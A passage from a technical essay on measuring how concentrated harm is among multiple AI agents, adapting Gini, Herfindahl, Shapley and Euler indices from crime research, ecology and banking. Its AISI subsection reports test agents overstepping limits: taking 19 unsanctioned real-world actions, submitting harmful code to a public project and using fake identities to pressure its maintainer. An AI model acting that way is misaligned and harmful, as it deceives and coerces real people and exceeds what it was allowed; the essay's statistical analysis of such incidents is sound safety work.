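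Agreement in sign has its own benchmark. It can be measured by the absolute value of the total contribution divided by the sum of the absolute contributions. This ratio is 1 if all agents pushed the risk in the same direction and 0 if their contributions cancelled out. If the signs of n agents' contributions are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, the ratio is about 1/√n, because the net total grows with √n and the sum of absolute values grows with n. This is accurate for normally distributed contributions, while contributions of equal size give about 0.8/√n. If ten agents' absolute contributions sum to 100 and their net effect is 30, the ratio is 0.30, close to the 0.32 expected by chance, so it gives no reason to think that they acted in concert.

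| Agents | Random stick: Gini | Random stick: largest share | Absolute normal values: Gini | Random signs: net / absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 46% | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 29% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 18% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 5% | 0.41 | 0.10 |

### More agents than incidents

Often the harm consists of separate incidents, such as deleted files or unauthorised payments. If there are fewer incidents than agents, some agents must have none. The most even outcome possible is one incident each for as many agents as there are incidents, so

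> Lowest possible Gini coefficient = 1 − incidents / agents

Five incidents among 100 agents give a coefficient of at least 0.95, whatever the agents are like.

Criminologists have this problem when they measure how concentrated crime is across the streets of a city. In Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, the simplest example is ten places with one crime each, which have a Gini coefficient of 0. If half the crimes drop out of the data at random, it jumps to 0.5, though nothing about the places has changed. Their correction rescales the coefficient so that the most even possible outcome scores 0. With n places and c crimes, where c is smaller than n, it is

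> Corrected Gini = 1 − (n / c) × (1 − Gini)

The Hague has 14,375 street segments, and from 2007 to 2009 the police recorded 37,121 break-ins and 7,135 assaults there. Assaults seemed more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.86 compared with 0.73 for break-ins. Correcting for cases with fewer crimes than segments leaves break-ins at 0.73, because they outnumbered the segments, but lowers assaults to 0.72. The apparent difference between the two crimes came almost entirely from the smaller number of assaults.

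The correction removes only the concentration that is logically unavoidable, but chance adds more. Suppose that incidents happen at random across a large population of identical agents, with an average of λ incidents per agent. The number of incidents per agent then follows a Poisson distribution. Its Gini coefficient is e^(−2λ) × (I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)), where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, a formula that Vila and Saulo use.

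| Incidents per agent | Lowest possible Gini | Gini from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.18 |

When there are as many incidents as agents, the floor is 0 and the correction changes nothing, even though chance alone produces a Gini coefficient of 0.52. A simulation is a better comparison for detecting real differences. Other criminologists have randomly distributed the recorded number of crimes across the places 99 times and used the average curve as the reference. Bernasco and Steenbeek prefer their formula because it is easier to apply and extends a familiar measure.

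Their conclusion about The Hague still holds under the stricter comparison. Random scattering would give a Gini coefficient of 0.34 for break-ins and, after correction, 0.35 for assaults, according to the Poisson formula. Both observed values are about twice as high. Some of the excess could still be due to differences in street length, since a longer segment has more room for crime.

The problem can persist even when incidents outnumber places. Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues find in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration* that the usual estimates are biased with several thousand incidents or fewer. To correct this, they estimate how the underlying rates vary between places and compute the index from those rates instead of the counts. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar build on earlier findings in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* that concentration can be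 a mechanical result of how much crime a city has. Serious incidents involving AI agents will usually number far fewer than several thousand.

### The 19 unsanctioned actions in UK tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents in one such test went beyond the simulation and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project, then used fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

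The test consisted of 122 runs. If each run counts as one agent, the 19 actions can involve at most 19 agents, so the Gini coefficient of the actions is at least 1 − 19/122 = 0.84. The actions occurred in only 10 runs, so 112 agents did nothing wrong, which raises the minimum to 0.92. Chance alone would also produce a high coefficient, since scattering 19 actions over 122 runs at random would give 0.86 on average.

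If the 19 actions had been scattered at random, they would also have fallen in about 18 runs instead of 10. This clustering isn't surprising, since AISI describe the actions as connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. An agent that has created a fake identity has a reason to use it again. Counting the runs with at least one such action therefore gives a sounder comparison with chance than counting the actions.

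Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, so the Herfindahl index across models is 0.81. These counts alone don't show that Mythos 5 was more prone to take them, because they also depend on how many runs each model made. If Mythos 5 had made 110 of the 122 runs, it would have taken about 17 of the actions even if all the models behaved alike. It made 43 runs and Sol made 35. Nine of Mythos 5's runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of Sol's (3%).

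The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs, but AISI's report doesn't give the number of runs per model, so we can't tell which of their clean records are evidence of a lower rate of misbehavior. A model with only three runs would have a clean record about half the time even if it misbehaved as often as Mythos 5.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one. For the AISI data it works like this:

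1. List the 122 runs with the model used in each, and mark the ten that included an unsanctioned action.
2. Shuffle the ten marks over the 122 runs at random, leaving the models where they are.
3. Count how many marks Mythos 5 receives.
4. Repeat many times, and find the proportion of shuffles in which it receives nine or more.

The exact probability is about 1 in 3,000. Anyone who singled out Mythos 5 after seeing the results should multiply it by seven, the number of models, but the result is still less than 1 in 400.

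The test assumes that the runs were independent and interchangeable, but there are reasons to doubt both. AISI report that one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and that later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often than the other models, the prompt could explain part of the difference. The figures are still good evidence that the model mattered, though weaker than the 1 in 3,000 figure implies.

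A permutation test over agents needs repeated observations. Shuffling the contributions 50, 25, 15, 10 and 0 among agents A to E always leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.46, because it doesn't depend on which agent made which contribution. With ten runs of the same five agents, one can shuffle the names within each run and test whether one agent has the largest contribution more often than chance would produce. If A had the largest contribution in six of the ten runs, that would be fairly strong evidence that the agents differ, since some agent would lead that often about 3% of the time if the five were interchangeable.

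### Agents with unequal exposure

Comparing runs per model is a way of allowing for exposure, the number of opportunities an agent had to do harm. Biologists need the same adjustment when they measure how unequally animals reproduce, because an animal that has lived longer has had more time to breed. Ross, Jaeggi and colleagues (2020), in *The multinomial index*, combine the adjustment with a chance benchmark. Applied to n agents with R incidents between them, their index is

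> n × sum of (share − exposure share)² − n × (1 − sum of exposure share²) / R

The exposure share is an agent's fraction of all runs or tasks. The first term measures how far the distribution of incidents across agents departs from their exposure shares, and the second is the average departure that chance alone would produce. The index is 0 if incidents are as concentrated as expected by chance, positive if they are more concentrated, and negative if they are less so.

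Suppose agent A handles 60% of the tasks and agents B to E handle 10% each, and that they cause 12, 2, 2, 2 and 2 incidents. Each agent's share of the incidents equals its share of the tasks, so the Gini coefficient of 0.40 reflects the uneven workload and is not in itself a reason to investigate A. The multinomial index is 0 − 0.15 = −0.15. It is negative because the incidents match the workloads more closely than they normally would by chance.

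Subtracting chance can overturn a finding. Ross and colleagues reanalysed data on 31 primate species, in which earlier work had found that males in larger groups share matings more equally. The pattern disappeared under the new index, because the older indices fall as group size grows, regardless of how the animals behave. An experimenter who uses the older indices to compare teams of 5 and 50 AI agents could likewise mistake an effect of team size for a difference in how evenly the agents share risk.

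When no formula exists for the concentration expected by chance, simulation can estimate it. *Determinants and Patterns of Reproductive Success in the Greater Horseshoe Bat* used 2,000 simulations for each test of whether breeding was more uneven than random.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much an index depends on which agents happen to be in the data. The analyst draws n agents from the original n with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recomputes the index and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting values form the interval.

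Such an interval can be wide. In the October 2026 arena described in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, 22 agents earned credits by adding to a shared graph of about 96,000 reasoning steps. The last Gini coefficient of their scores was 0.577, and 10,000 resamples gave an interval of 0.41 to 0.72. If a stick were broken at random into 22 pieces, the Gini coefficient of their lengths would average 0.48 and fall between 0.36 and 0.59 in 95% of cases. The scores are therefore compatible even with this crude benchmark, but the number of steps per agent is not, because its coefficient was 0.745.

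The first author created the platform and changed its reward rules twice during the study, so the study is not an independent audit. However, the data through 25 October 09:14 are archived, so other researchers can check the calculation.

The interval's meaning is also unclear, because the 22 agents were all the agents on the platform, not a sample from a larger group. Bernasco and Steenbeek make the same point about crime research, which usually covers every street in a city and so, strictly speaking, has no sampling error to estimate. For the arena, the interval makes sense only if the goal is to generalise to other agents that might have joined.

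The interval also doesn't cover changes over time, because resampling the agents doesn't simulate a change in the rules. On 19 October the top four agents held 97.2% of the total score, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.79 for 22 agents, above the upper end of the interval. Six days later, after two rule changes, they held 49.4%.

The bootstrap becomes erratic with very few agents. In the five-agent example, about a third of resamples would omit A, which accounts for half the harm. For simple random samples, Bernasco and Steenbeek suggest the jackknife, which recomputes the index with each unit left out in turn. For A to E, this gives Gini coefficients between 0.33 and 0.52 and a standard error of 0.13. That estimate is rough, but the error is large enough to make the second decimal of 0.46 meaningless.

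### Attribution error, luck and lasting differences

An agent's measured contribution in one run can be high for several reasons. The attribution may be inaccurate, for instance because a Shapley estimate used too few random orders. The agent may have had bad luck in that run, such as receiving the one misleading document. Or the agent may be consistently more harmful than the others. Only the last of these gives an operator a reason to expect the same agent to cause trouble next time.

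Repetition can separate these causes. Repeating the attribution on the same run with new random orders shows how large the estimation error is. Running the same agents again on the same kind of task shows how much luck matters. If each of R runs has one attribution, and errors and luck are independent, then

> variance of the agents' averages = lasting variance + (luck variance + error variance) / R

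Suppose an agent's measured contribution has a variance of 125 between runs, and repeated attributions show that 25 of this is estimation error. Over five runs, luck and estimation error together add 125 / 5 = 25 to the variance of the agents' averages. If those averages have a variance of 30, only about 5 of it reflects lasting differences between agents.

The measured concentration also depends on whether contributions are added up across runs before the Gini coefficient is computed. Take ten identical agents whose contributions in each run are independent exponential draws. The Gini coefficient of a single run averages 0.45, and averaging the coefficients of a hundred runs still gives about 0.45. If one instead adds up each agent's contributions first and then computes the coefficient, it falls to about 0.22 over five runs, 0.16 over ten and 0.05 over a hundred. Averaging the coefficients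 makes the estimate more precise but keeps the concentration that chance produces in each run, while adding the contributions first removes most of it over many runs, so that what remains mainly reflects lasting differences between agents.

Which of these causes to remove depends on the question. If a company wants to know which agent produced a particular loss, only the attribution error is noise, because an unlucky agent still caused the loss. If the company wants to know which agent to replace, luck is noise too, and a single accident is rarely enough evidence to decide.

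## Risk concentration in banking, investment and competition law

Telling lasting differences from luck takes many observations, and investors and banks often have decades of them. According to *Concentration indicators*, analysts began applying indices of industrial concentration to portfolio risk in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

### Equal money, unequal risk

An investor who puts half her money into stocks and half into bonds has divided the money evenly, but probably not the risk. Suppose the stocks have a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 24%, the bonds have a volatility of 10%, and their returns are independent. Halving each volatility gives 12% and 5%, so the portfolio's volatility is √(12² + 5²) = 13%.

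Euler allocation divides this 13 between the two assets:

> Contribution of an asset = its weight × the derivative of portfolio risk with respect to that weight

The weight is the fraction of the money in the asset. The derivative is the rate at which the portfolio's risk rises as the investor adds a little more of that asset. The derivative for the stocks is 0.5 × 0.24² / 0.13 = 0.222, so they contribute 0.5 × 0.222 = 0.111, or 11.1 of the portfolio's 13 points of risk. The bonds contribute the other 1.9. The stocks hold half the money but account for 85% of the risk, so the Herfindahl index is 0.50 for the money and 0.75 for the risk.

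The contributions add up to the total because doubling every holding doubles the volatility. Euler's theorem guarantees the sum for any smooth risk measure that scales in this way. Other attributions give different answers for the same portfolio, taking cash as the baseline:

| Attribution | Stocks | Bonds | Total | Stocks' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 11.1 | 1.9 | 13 | 85% |
| Shapley | 10 | 3 | 13 | 77% |
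| Leave-one-out | 8 | 1 | 9 | 89% |

If the risk measure is the variance instead of the volatility, the Shapley shares equal the Euler shares for any number of assets, because the Shapley value splits each covariance equally between the two assets involved. An analyst can then calculate the shares from the covariances alone, without evaluating every group of assets. Tang and colleagues also used variances as risk measures, but this shortcut requires an outcome that is a sum of separate parts, such as a portfolio's return, and agents that react to one another don't produce such a sum.

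Maillard, Roncalli and Teiletche (2008), in *On the properties of equally-weighted risk contributions portfolios*, studied portfolios in which every asset contributes the same amount of risk. With two assets, the weights must be inversely proportional to the volatilities, whatever the correlation. The investor above would need 29% in stocks and 71% in bonds.

With more assets, the correlations matter too. One of their examples has four assets with volatilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The first two tend to move together and the last two in opposite directions. With a quarter of the money in each, the assets contribute 12%, 26%, 14% and 47% of the risk. The third is three times as volatile as the first but contributes only slightly more risk, because its movements partly cancel those of the fourth.

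### The least risky portfolio is the most concentrated

Maillard and colleagues then compared three strategies on historical data: equal money in each asset, equal risk from each asset, and the mix with the lowest estimated variance. They rebuilt each portfolio monthly, using covariances from the previous year's daily returns, and computed the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index of the risk contributions. They rescaled the Herfindahl index so its minimum is 0.

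| Assets | Strategy | Volatility | Gini of risk | Rescaled Herfindahl of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 US industry sectors, 1973–2008 | equal money | 16.2% | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| | equal risk | 15.4% | 0 | 0 |
| | minimum variance | 12.4% | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 8 farm commodities, 1979–2008 | equal money | 12.4% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| | equal risk | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| | minimum variance | 10.0% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
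| 13 global asset classes, 1995–2008 | equal money | 10.9% | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| | equal risk | 4.9% | 0 | 0 |
| | minimum variance | 3.2% | 0.85 | 0.59 |

In all three cases, the portfolio with the least risk had the most concentrated risk. For the global assets, the minimum-variance portfolio had less than a third of the volatility of the equal-weight portfolio, but its Gini coefficient was more than twice as high. An investor who judged these portfolios by concentration alone would therefore have rejected the least risky one.

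The equal-risk strategy's zeros follow from its construction, so they don't show that later losses fell equally on all assets. But Maillard and colleagues cite earlier work by Qian, who found that estimated risk contributions predict each position's share of actual losses fairly well, especially when losses are large.

The two indices can also rank portfolios differently in these data. With equal money in each asset, the global portfolio has a higher Gini coefficient than the commodity portfolio but a lower Herfindahl index.

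*General nonconvex formulations* extends the Herfindahl index to the Euler shares of other risk measures. The index ranges from 1/N to 1 for N assets, but the upper limit holds only if no contribution is negative. An asset that hedges the others can have a negative contribution, which has the same consequences as an agent that lowers the risk.

Attilio Meucci's *effective number of bets* addresses a different problem, which is that a portfolio's assets can be numerous but move together. He replaces the assets with uncorrelated combinations of them, finds each combination's share of the portfolio's variance, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Suppose an investor splits her money equally between two equally volatile assets with a correlation of 0.9. Their Euler shares are 50% each, so the effective number of assets is 2. But all the variance comes from one combination,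 the two assets moving together, so the effective number of bets is 1.

For an operator with two copies of a model that make the same mistakes, 1 is probably the more useful answer. But Meucci's original method, which finds the combinations by principal component analysis, would also give 1 if the correlation were only 0.1.

### Few large loans and many small ones

In lending, concentration adds to the risk. Suppose two banks each lend 100 million, one split equally among 1,000 borrowers and the other among ten. Every borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank recovers nothing from those that do. Both banks expect to lose 2 million. If defaults are independent, the bank with ten borrowers has an 18% chance of losing at least 10 million, because each of its loans is that large. The other bank would lose that much only if at least 100 borrowers defaulted, which practically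 never happens when the expected number is 20.

Defaults usually aren't independent, since a recession hurts many borrowers at once. If all borrowers have the same default probability p, and r is the correlation between any two defaults, then

> Variance of the loss rate = p × (1 − p) × (r + (1 − r) × Herfindahl index)

The r in the bracket is the risk that remains however widely the bank spreads its loans. The second term, which is proportional to the Herfindahl index, is the extra risk from lending too much to too few borrowers. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the loss rate is 3.2% for the bank with 1,000 borrowers and 5.3% for the bank with ten.

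For equal loans, the bracketed term in the lenders' formula is the reciprocal of the effective number of forecasters that Begin and colleagues calculated for copies of a language model.

International capital rules for banks, known as Basel II and III, allow banks to use a model that leaves out the second term. As Gordy and Lütkebohmert (2013), in *Granularity Adjustment for Regulatory Capital Assessment*, explain, the model assumes that a bank has diversified away every risk specific to one borrower. The *granularity adjustment* estimates the missing amount. It is the unexpected loss of the real portfolio minus that of an imaginary one with the same risk characteristics but infinitely many tiny loans. An approximate formula appears in Deutsche Bundesbank's *Concentration risk in credit portfolios* (2006):

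> Granularity adjustment ≈ −1 / (2h) × d/dx ( V × h / E′ )

Here x is the state of the economy and h is its probability density. V is the variance of the loss for a given x, and E′ is the rate at which the expected loss changes with x. The analyst evaluates the formula at a very bad state. If the borrowers differ only in the size of their loans, V is proportional to the Herfindahl index and nothing else in the formula depends on how the bank divided its money among them, so the whole adjustment is proportional to the index.

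Real borrowers differ in other ways, but the Bundesbank's economists still found a nearly linear relationship across 58 German loan portfolios. Small portfolios deviated more from it, because differences in default probability average out less in them. An index of exposures doesn't reflect these differences, so the Bundesbank expects the adjustment to be more informative for small portfolios. Most systems of AI agents are small by this standard.

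In large portfolios, those with at least 1,000 exposures, the adjustment raised the value-at-risk by a modest 3 to 8%. Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank has only a small, fixed probability of exceeding.

Concentration in one industry can matter more than concentration in one borrower. The Bundesbank took the German banking system's loans across 11 sectors, which had a Herfindahl index of 0.18, and modelled a shift of lending into capital goods that raised the index to 0.68. The capital needed to cover unexpected losses rose by 37%, even though every borrower kept the same default probability. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that a bank with a thousand borrowers in one industry faces more risk from the industry than from its largest borrower.

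Banks often can't get complete data on small loans, so Gordy and Lütkebohmert derive upper and lower bounds on the adjustment for a bank with incomplete information. An investigator can bound the Herfindahl index of a harm in the same way. Suppose the investigator knows only that the total harm was 100 and that the two largest contributors, A and B, added 50 and 25. No other agent added more than 25, so the index must lie between 0.31 and 0.375. Its true value in the five-agent example is 0.345, so examining C, D and E would have told the investigator little more.

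### The properties of a credit concentration index

Becker, Düllmann and Pisarek translated a list of desirable properties from industrial economics to loan portfolios. Calabrese and Porro (2012), in *Single-name concentration risk in credit portfolios*, compare several indices against six such properties:

| Property | Requirement | Gini | Herfindahl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer principle | moving money from a smaller loan to a larger one doesn't lower the index | yes | yes |
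| Uniform distribution | the index is lowest when all loans are equal | yes | yes |
| Lorenz criterion | if the k largest loans hold at least as much in one portfolio as in another of equal number, for every k, its index is at least as high | yes | yes |
| Superadditivity | merging loans doesn't lower the index | no | yes |
| Independence of loan quantity | if all loans are equal, having more of them doesn't raise the index | yes | yes |
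| Irrelevance of small exposures | adding a small enough loan doesn't raise the index | no | yes |

Calabrese and Porro prove that any index with the first and last properties has all six. They also prove that the Gini coefficient has four of them, and the five-agent example shows that it lacks the other two. Merging C, D and E lowered the coefficient from 0.46 to 0.17, and adding a harmless agent raised it to 0.55. It fails both because it compares each loan with an equal split among all the loans. A tiny new loan falls far below that split and makes the portfolio look more unequal, although the bank now depends slightly less on its largest borrowers.

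The last property is nearly the opposite of Hurley and Rickard's Babies criterion, which requires the index to rise when a member with nothing joins. The Gini coefficient passed all six of their tests but fails two of the properties listed here. Each list suits its purpose, since Hurley and Rickard wanted to measure inequality and lenders want to know how few borrowers could ruin them.

The Hall-Tideman index, which has all six credit properties, shows that the Gini coefficient needs only one more piece of information. In terms of the ordinary coefficient, Calabrese and Porro's formula for the index gives

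> Effective number = n × (1 − Gini coefficient)

For agents A to E, this is 5 × 0.54 = 2.7. With a sixth, harmless agent, it is also 2.7 (6 × 0.45).

Adding a small loan can lower a bank's Herfindahl index, which is reasonable because such a loan is usually prudent. The same property is awkward when the index measures shares of harm. If a sixth agent joined A to E and added 100 units of harm, total harm would double, but the index would fall from 0.345 to 0.336.

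Lenders also have to decide what counts as one borrower. The Bundesbank advises treating legally connected companies as one borrower and adding up all loans to the same borrower, because the bank can lose them all at once. An operator could group agents in a similar way by asking which of them would fail together.

### Dividing the risk of a banking system

Regulators also want to know how much each bank adds to the danger of a crisis. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, treat the banking system as a portfolio of banks and use the Shapley value to divide its risk among them. In their model, a bank fails if the value of its assets falls below a threshold. That value depends partly on luck specific to the bank and partly on a factor common to all banks. The main risk measure is expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst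 0.2% of cases, and v(S) is the expected shortfall of a system containing only the banks in S.

One hypothetical system has three big banks, which together make up 40% of its size, and 25 small ones. All have the same default probability and the same dependence on the common factor. A big bank is between five and six times as large as a small one but accounts for about 18 times as much of the risk, and the three big banks together account for 68% of it. The effective number of banks, calculated from the Herfindahl index, is 14.8 by size but only 6.3 by risk.

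The risk is more concentrated than size because expected shortfall covers only extreme losses. If a small bank failing with some group of others would cause an extreme loss, so would a big bank failing with the same group. The reverse isn't always true, so big banks take part in more of the extreme cases. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016) prove in a later journal version, *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, that systemic importance rises more than proportionally with size, other things being equal.

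If the risk measure were the average loss instead, each bank's contribution in the example would be proportional to its size. The choice between measuring typical and extreme losses can therefore change the measured concentration by itself. Operators of AI agents face the same choice, for instance between the average loss from errors and the loss on the worst day in a year.

Tarashev and colleagues also show how much two reasonable ways of attributing risk can differ. Their example has five banks that each make up 7% of the system's total size and five that each make up 13%. They measure risk by value-at-risk. At one level of correlation, the loss at the chosen percentile is exactly what the system loses when two large banks fail. The Shapley value assigns 34% of the risk to the small banks, because adding them to smaller groups of banks raises the risk of those groups. The other method assigns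 each bank its expected loss given that the system's loss is at that percentile, so the small banks get 0% of the risk and the large banks get 100%.

At a somewhat higher correlation, the loss at the same percentile corresponds to four small banks failing. The second procedure now assigns 100% to the small banks and 0% to the large ones, while the Shapley shares barely move, to 28% for the small banks and 72% for the large ones. Swings this large depend on losses coming in fixed amounts, but Tarashev and colleagues report that the qualitative difference remains when they relax this assumption.

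They recommend the Shapley value for setting capital requirements because it captures how a bank raises the risk of other banks. The second procedure suits insurance premiums, which should match the losses an insurer expects to pay for each bank. An operator who wants to prevent accidents among AI agents and an insurer who only has to price the risk of accidents likewise need different attributions.

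The banks in this model don't lend to one another, so one bank's failure can't cause another's. Tarashev and colleagues left out chains of failures for simplicity and acknowledge that such chains probably matter. Among AI agents that pass each other false information, they could account for most of the risk.

In *Using Shapley’s asymmetric power index to measure banks’ contributions to systemic risk*, Garratt, Webber and Willison treat systemic risk differently, as the danger that total losses cross a critical threshold. They measure a bank's contribution with a generalisation of the Shapley value. Their approach may suit harms that either happen or don't, such as an attacker gaining control of a server.

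### CoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier's CoVaR starts from the individual bank instead of dividing up a total. In its best-known form, it is the value-at-risk of the whole system when one bank is in distress. Comparing that figure with the system's value-at-risk when the bank is in its normal state measures the bank's importance.

Tarashev and colleagues point out that the results need not add up to the risk of the system. Suppose two banks always fail together and each loses 50. The result for each bank is 100, because the system loses 100 whenever that bank is in distress. The two results add up to 200, but the system can never lose more than 100. A regulator can use such figures to rank banks, but converting them into shares would give numbers that look like an attribution and don't divide any actual amount of risk.

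CoVaR also measures association rather than causation, so a bank that is harmed by every crisis but starts none can score as high as one that starts them. A similar measure might still help an analyst who has only logs of AI agents and cannot re-run the system to choose which agents to examine first.

### Merger thresholds

Competition authorities attach legal consequences to particular values of the Herfindahl index. They write market shares as percentages, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. In their Merger Guidelines of December 2023, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classify a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. They presume that a merger would harm competition if it leaves the market above this level and raises the index by more than 100 points. The merging companies can try to rebut the presumption.

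Merging companies with shares of a% and b% raises the index by 2ab, so a merger between companies with 10% and 6% adds 120 points.

These thresholds would be useless for most systems of AI agents. If five agents contribute equally to a harm, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000, so every system with five agents or fewer is "highly concentrated" however the harm is divided. Larger systems can also exceed the threshold by chance. If a harm is divided at random among n agents, as in the random stick model, the expected index is 2 / (n + 1). For ten agents this is about 1,818 points, just above the threshold.

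The thresholds also reflect a specific concern that sellers can raise prices more easily when a market has few of them. Even there, choosing the right number takes judgement. The agencies' 2010 guidelines had set the line at 2,500 points and required an increase of more than 200 for the presumption. Nobody has comparable experience of how the concentration of harm among AI agents relates to outcomes an operator wants to avoid.

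### What carries over to AI agents

The indices carry over easily to multi-agent systems, as does the distinction between dividing resources evenly and dividing risk evenly. An operator who gives five agents the same number of tasks, like the investor who split her money equally between stocks and bonds, has not necessarily divided the risk equally. But the financial methods rely on conditions that AI agents often don't meet.

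Euler allocation needs contributors that can grow or shrink gradually. An investor can hold 1% more of a stock, but an agent with a distinct role is usually either present or absent. An operator could add copies or tasks in small steps, but doubling every agent's workload might not double the harm, in which case the agents' contributions may not sum to the total risk.

Banks can also measure every loss in money. The harms from AI agents may include a deleted file, a leaked password and a fake identity, and an analyst has to choose how much weight to give each. Suppose agent A takes nine minor harmful actions and agent B takes one serious one. If all actions count equally, A accounts for 90% of the harm. If the serious action counts as much as nine minor ones, A accounts for 50%, and if it counts as much as 81, A accounts for 10%. For such harms, the choice of weights can affect the measured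 concentration more than the choice of index.

The lack of long data series is harder to overcome. Maillard and colleagues used daily returns to estimate 13 volatilities and 78 correlations for 13 global assets. Twenty agents would require 210 such estimates, and a developer who replaces the underlying model may have to start again. Extreme losses are even harder to estimate, because a thousand runs contain only two from the worst 0.2%. Banks have this problem too, and Tarashev and colleagues warn that estimates of expected shortfall from actual losses are very noisy.

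Banks and borrowers also have stable legal identities. Germany's central bank keeps a register of all loans of €1.5 million or more, so an analyst can follow the same borrower for years. An AI agent may exist for an hour, and its successor may have the same name but run on a different model.

A bank knows the size of its loans, so it can measure their concentration before any borrower defaults. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is probably a list of limits, such as how much money each can spend without approval. The Herfindahl index of those limits would measure how concentrated the potential for direct losses is, but it would not cover indirect routes to loss, such as forged invoices.

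## Concentration in simulated economies, markets and social networks

Researchers who study AI agents lack the decades of data that banks have, but they can simulate an economy and rerun it with some of the agents' actions changed. Tang and colleagues did this in the January 2026 study that introduced a risk concentration index for language-model agents, and concluded that extreme events are "typically driven by a small subset of agents". The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most of the values they report are close to what chance would produce.

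### Three simulated systems

The first simulation, EconAgent, is a small economy. At each step an agent decides whether to work and what fraction of its resources to consume, and the simulator computes prices, wages and inflation. In the second, TwinMarket, agents trade ten indices, each covering one industry. They can buy a chosen quantity of an index, sell their entire holding of it, or do nothing. In the third, SocialNetwork, agents can publish posts and like, dislike or ignore the posts they see.

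| Simulation | Agents | Average steps | Risk measure | Baseline action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent | 10 | 33.8 | variance of errors in forecasting inflation | work, and consume 80% |
| TwinMarket | 10 | 27.2 | variance of errors in forecasting market returns | hold |
| SocialNetwork | 20 | 20.6 | variance of the agents' beliefs | neither post nor react |

In the economy and the market, the forecast is simply that the next value will equal the last one. The risk measure is then a running average of squared errors:

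> Risk now = 0.94 × risk one step ago + 0.06 × (error one step ago)²

Steady inflation of 10% counts as no risk, while a single jump produces two errors, one on the way up and one on the way down. An error loses half its weight after about 11 steps, so an agent that behaves erratically near the end of a run tends to get a larger contribution than one that behaved the same way at the start.

In the social network, fixed equations update the agents' beliefs. Liking a post moves an agent's belief toward the one the post expresses, and disliking it moves the belief away. An agent also becomes more extreme when its own posts get more likes than dislikes. An agent that likes posts from the opposite camp can therefore lower polarisation and have a negative contribution.

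Experts set the risk level above which a run counted as an extreme event. Tang and colleagues collected five extreme runs of each simulation with each of five language models: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2. By late 2026 all five models were old or small, and newer ones might behave differently.

### From single actions to one index

Tang and colleagues estimated a Shapley value for every action separately. An average run has 338 actions in the economy, 272 in the market and 412 in the social network. With 1,000 random orders, one run of the economy requires about 338,000 counterfactual runs. This is feasible because the counterfactual runs replay the other agents' recorded actions, so they presumably don't call the language model again.

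Replaying actions is a strength of the study because each contribution is calculated from outcomes that the simulator computed, whereas in failure tracing a language model only guesses what would have happened. However, replaying can attribute risk to the agents that reacted to a mistake instead of the one that made it, as with the misread chart in the factory.

The next step is to add up each agent's scores and take the absolute value of the total. Agent risk concentration is the ordinary Gini coefficient of these absolute values. It can't exceed 0.90 with 10 agents or 0.95 with 20, although Tang and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. Without the signs, an agent that did a lot to calm the others in the social network would raise the index just as a disruptive agent would.

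The index also depends on the choice of baseline. An action identical to the baseline always scores zero, because replacing it changes nothing. A trader that holds its portfolio throughout therefore contributes zero, and the market index partly measures how unevenly the agents trade. Similarly, an agent that never posts or reacts contributes zero to polarisation, even if its beliefs are extreme.

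### The reported values and chance

The table compares the ranges reported across the five models with two chance benchmarks from earlier: a total divided at random among the agents, and contributions drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero.

| Simulation | Reported index | Total divided at random | Normal noise | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent (10 agents) | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 3.9 to 5.4 |
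| TwinMarket (10 agents) | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| SocialNetwork (20 agents) | 0.33 to 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.40 | 12.0 to 13.4 |

The social network results don't support the claim. None of the five values exceeds either benchmark, and all are lower than a random division of the total would normally produce.

For the other two simulations, the benchmark's spread matters as well as its average. If each reported value is the average of five runs, random division among ten agents would give a value between 0.37 and 0.53 in 95% of cases. All the market values lie in this range. The evidence for the market is somewhat stronger when the benchmark is normal noise, for which a five-run average rarely exceeds about 0.45. The evidence is strongest for the economy, where all the values exceed 0.45 and the highest also exceed 0.53.

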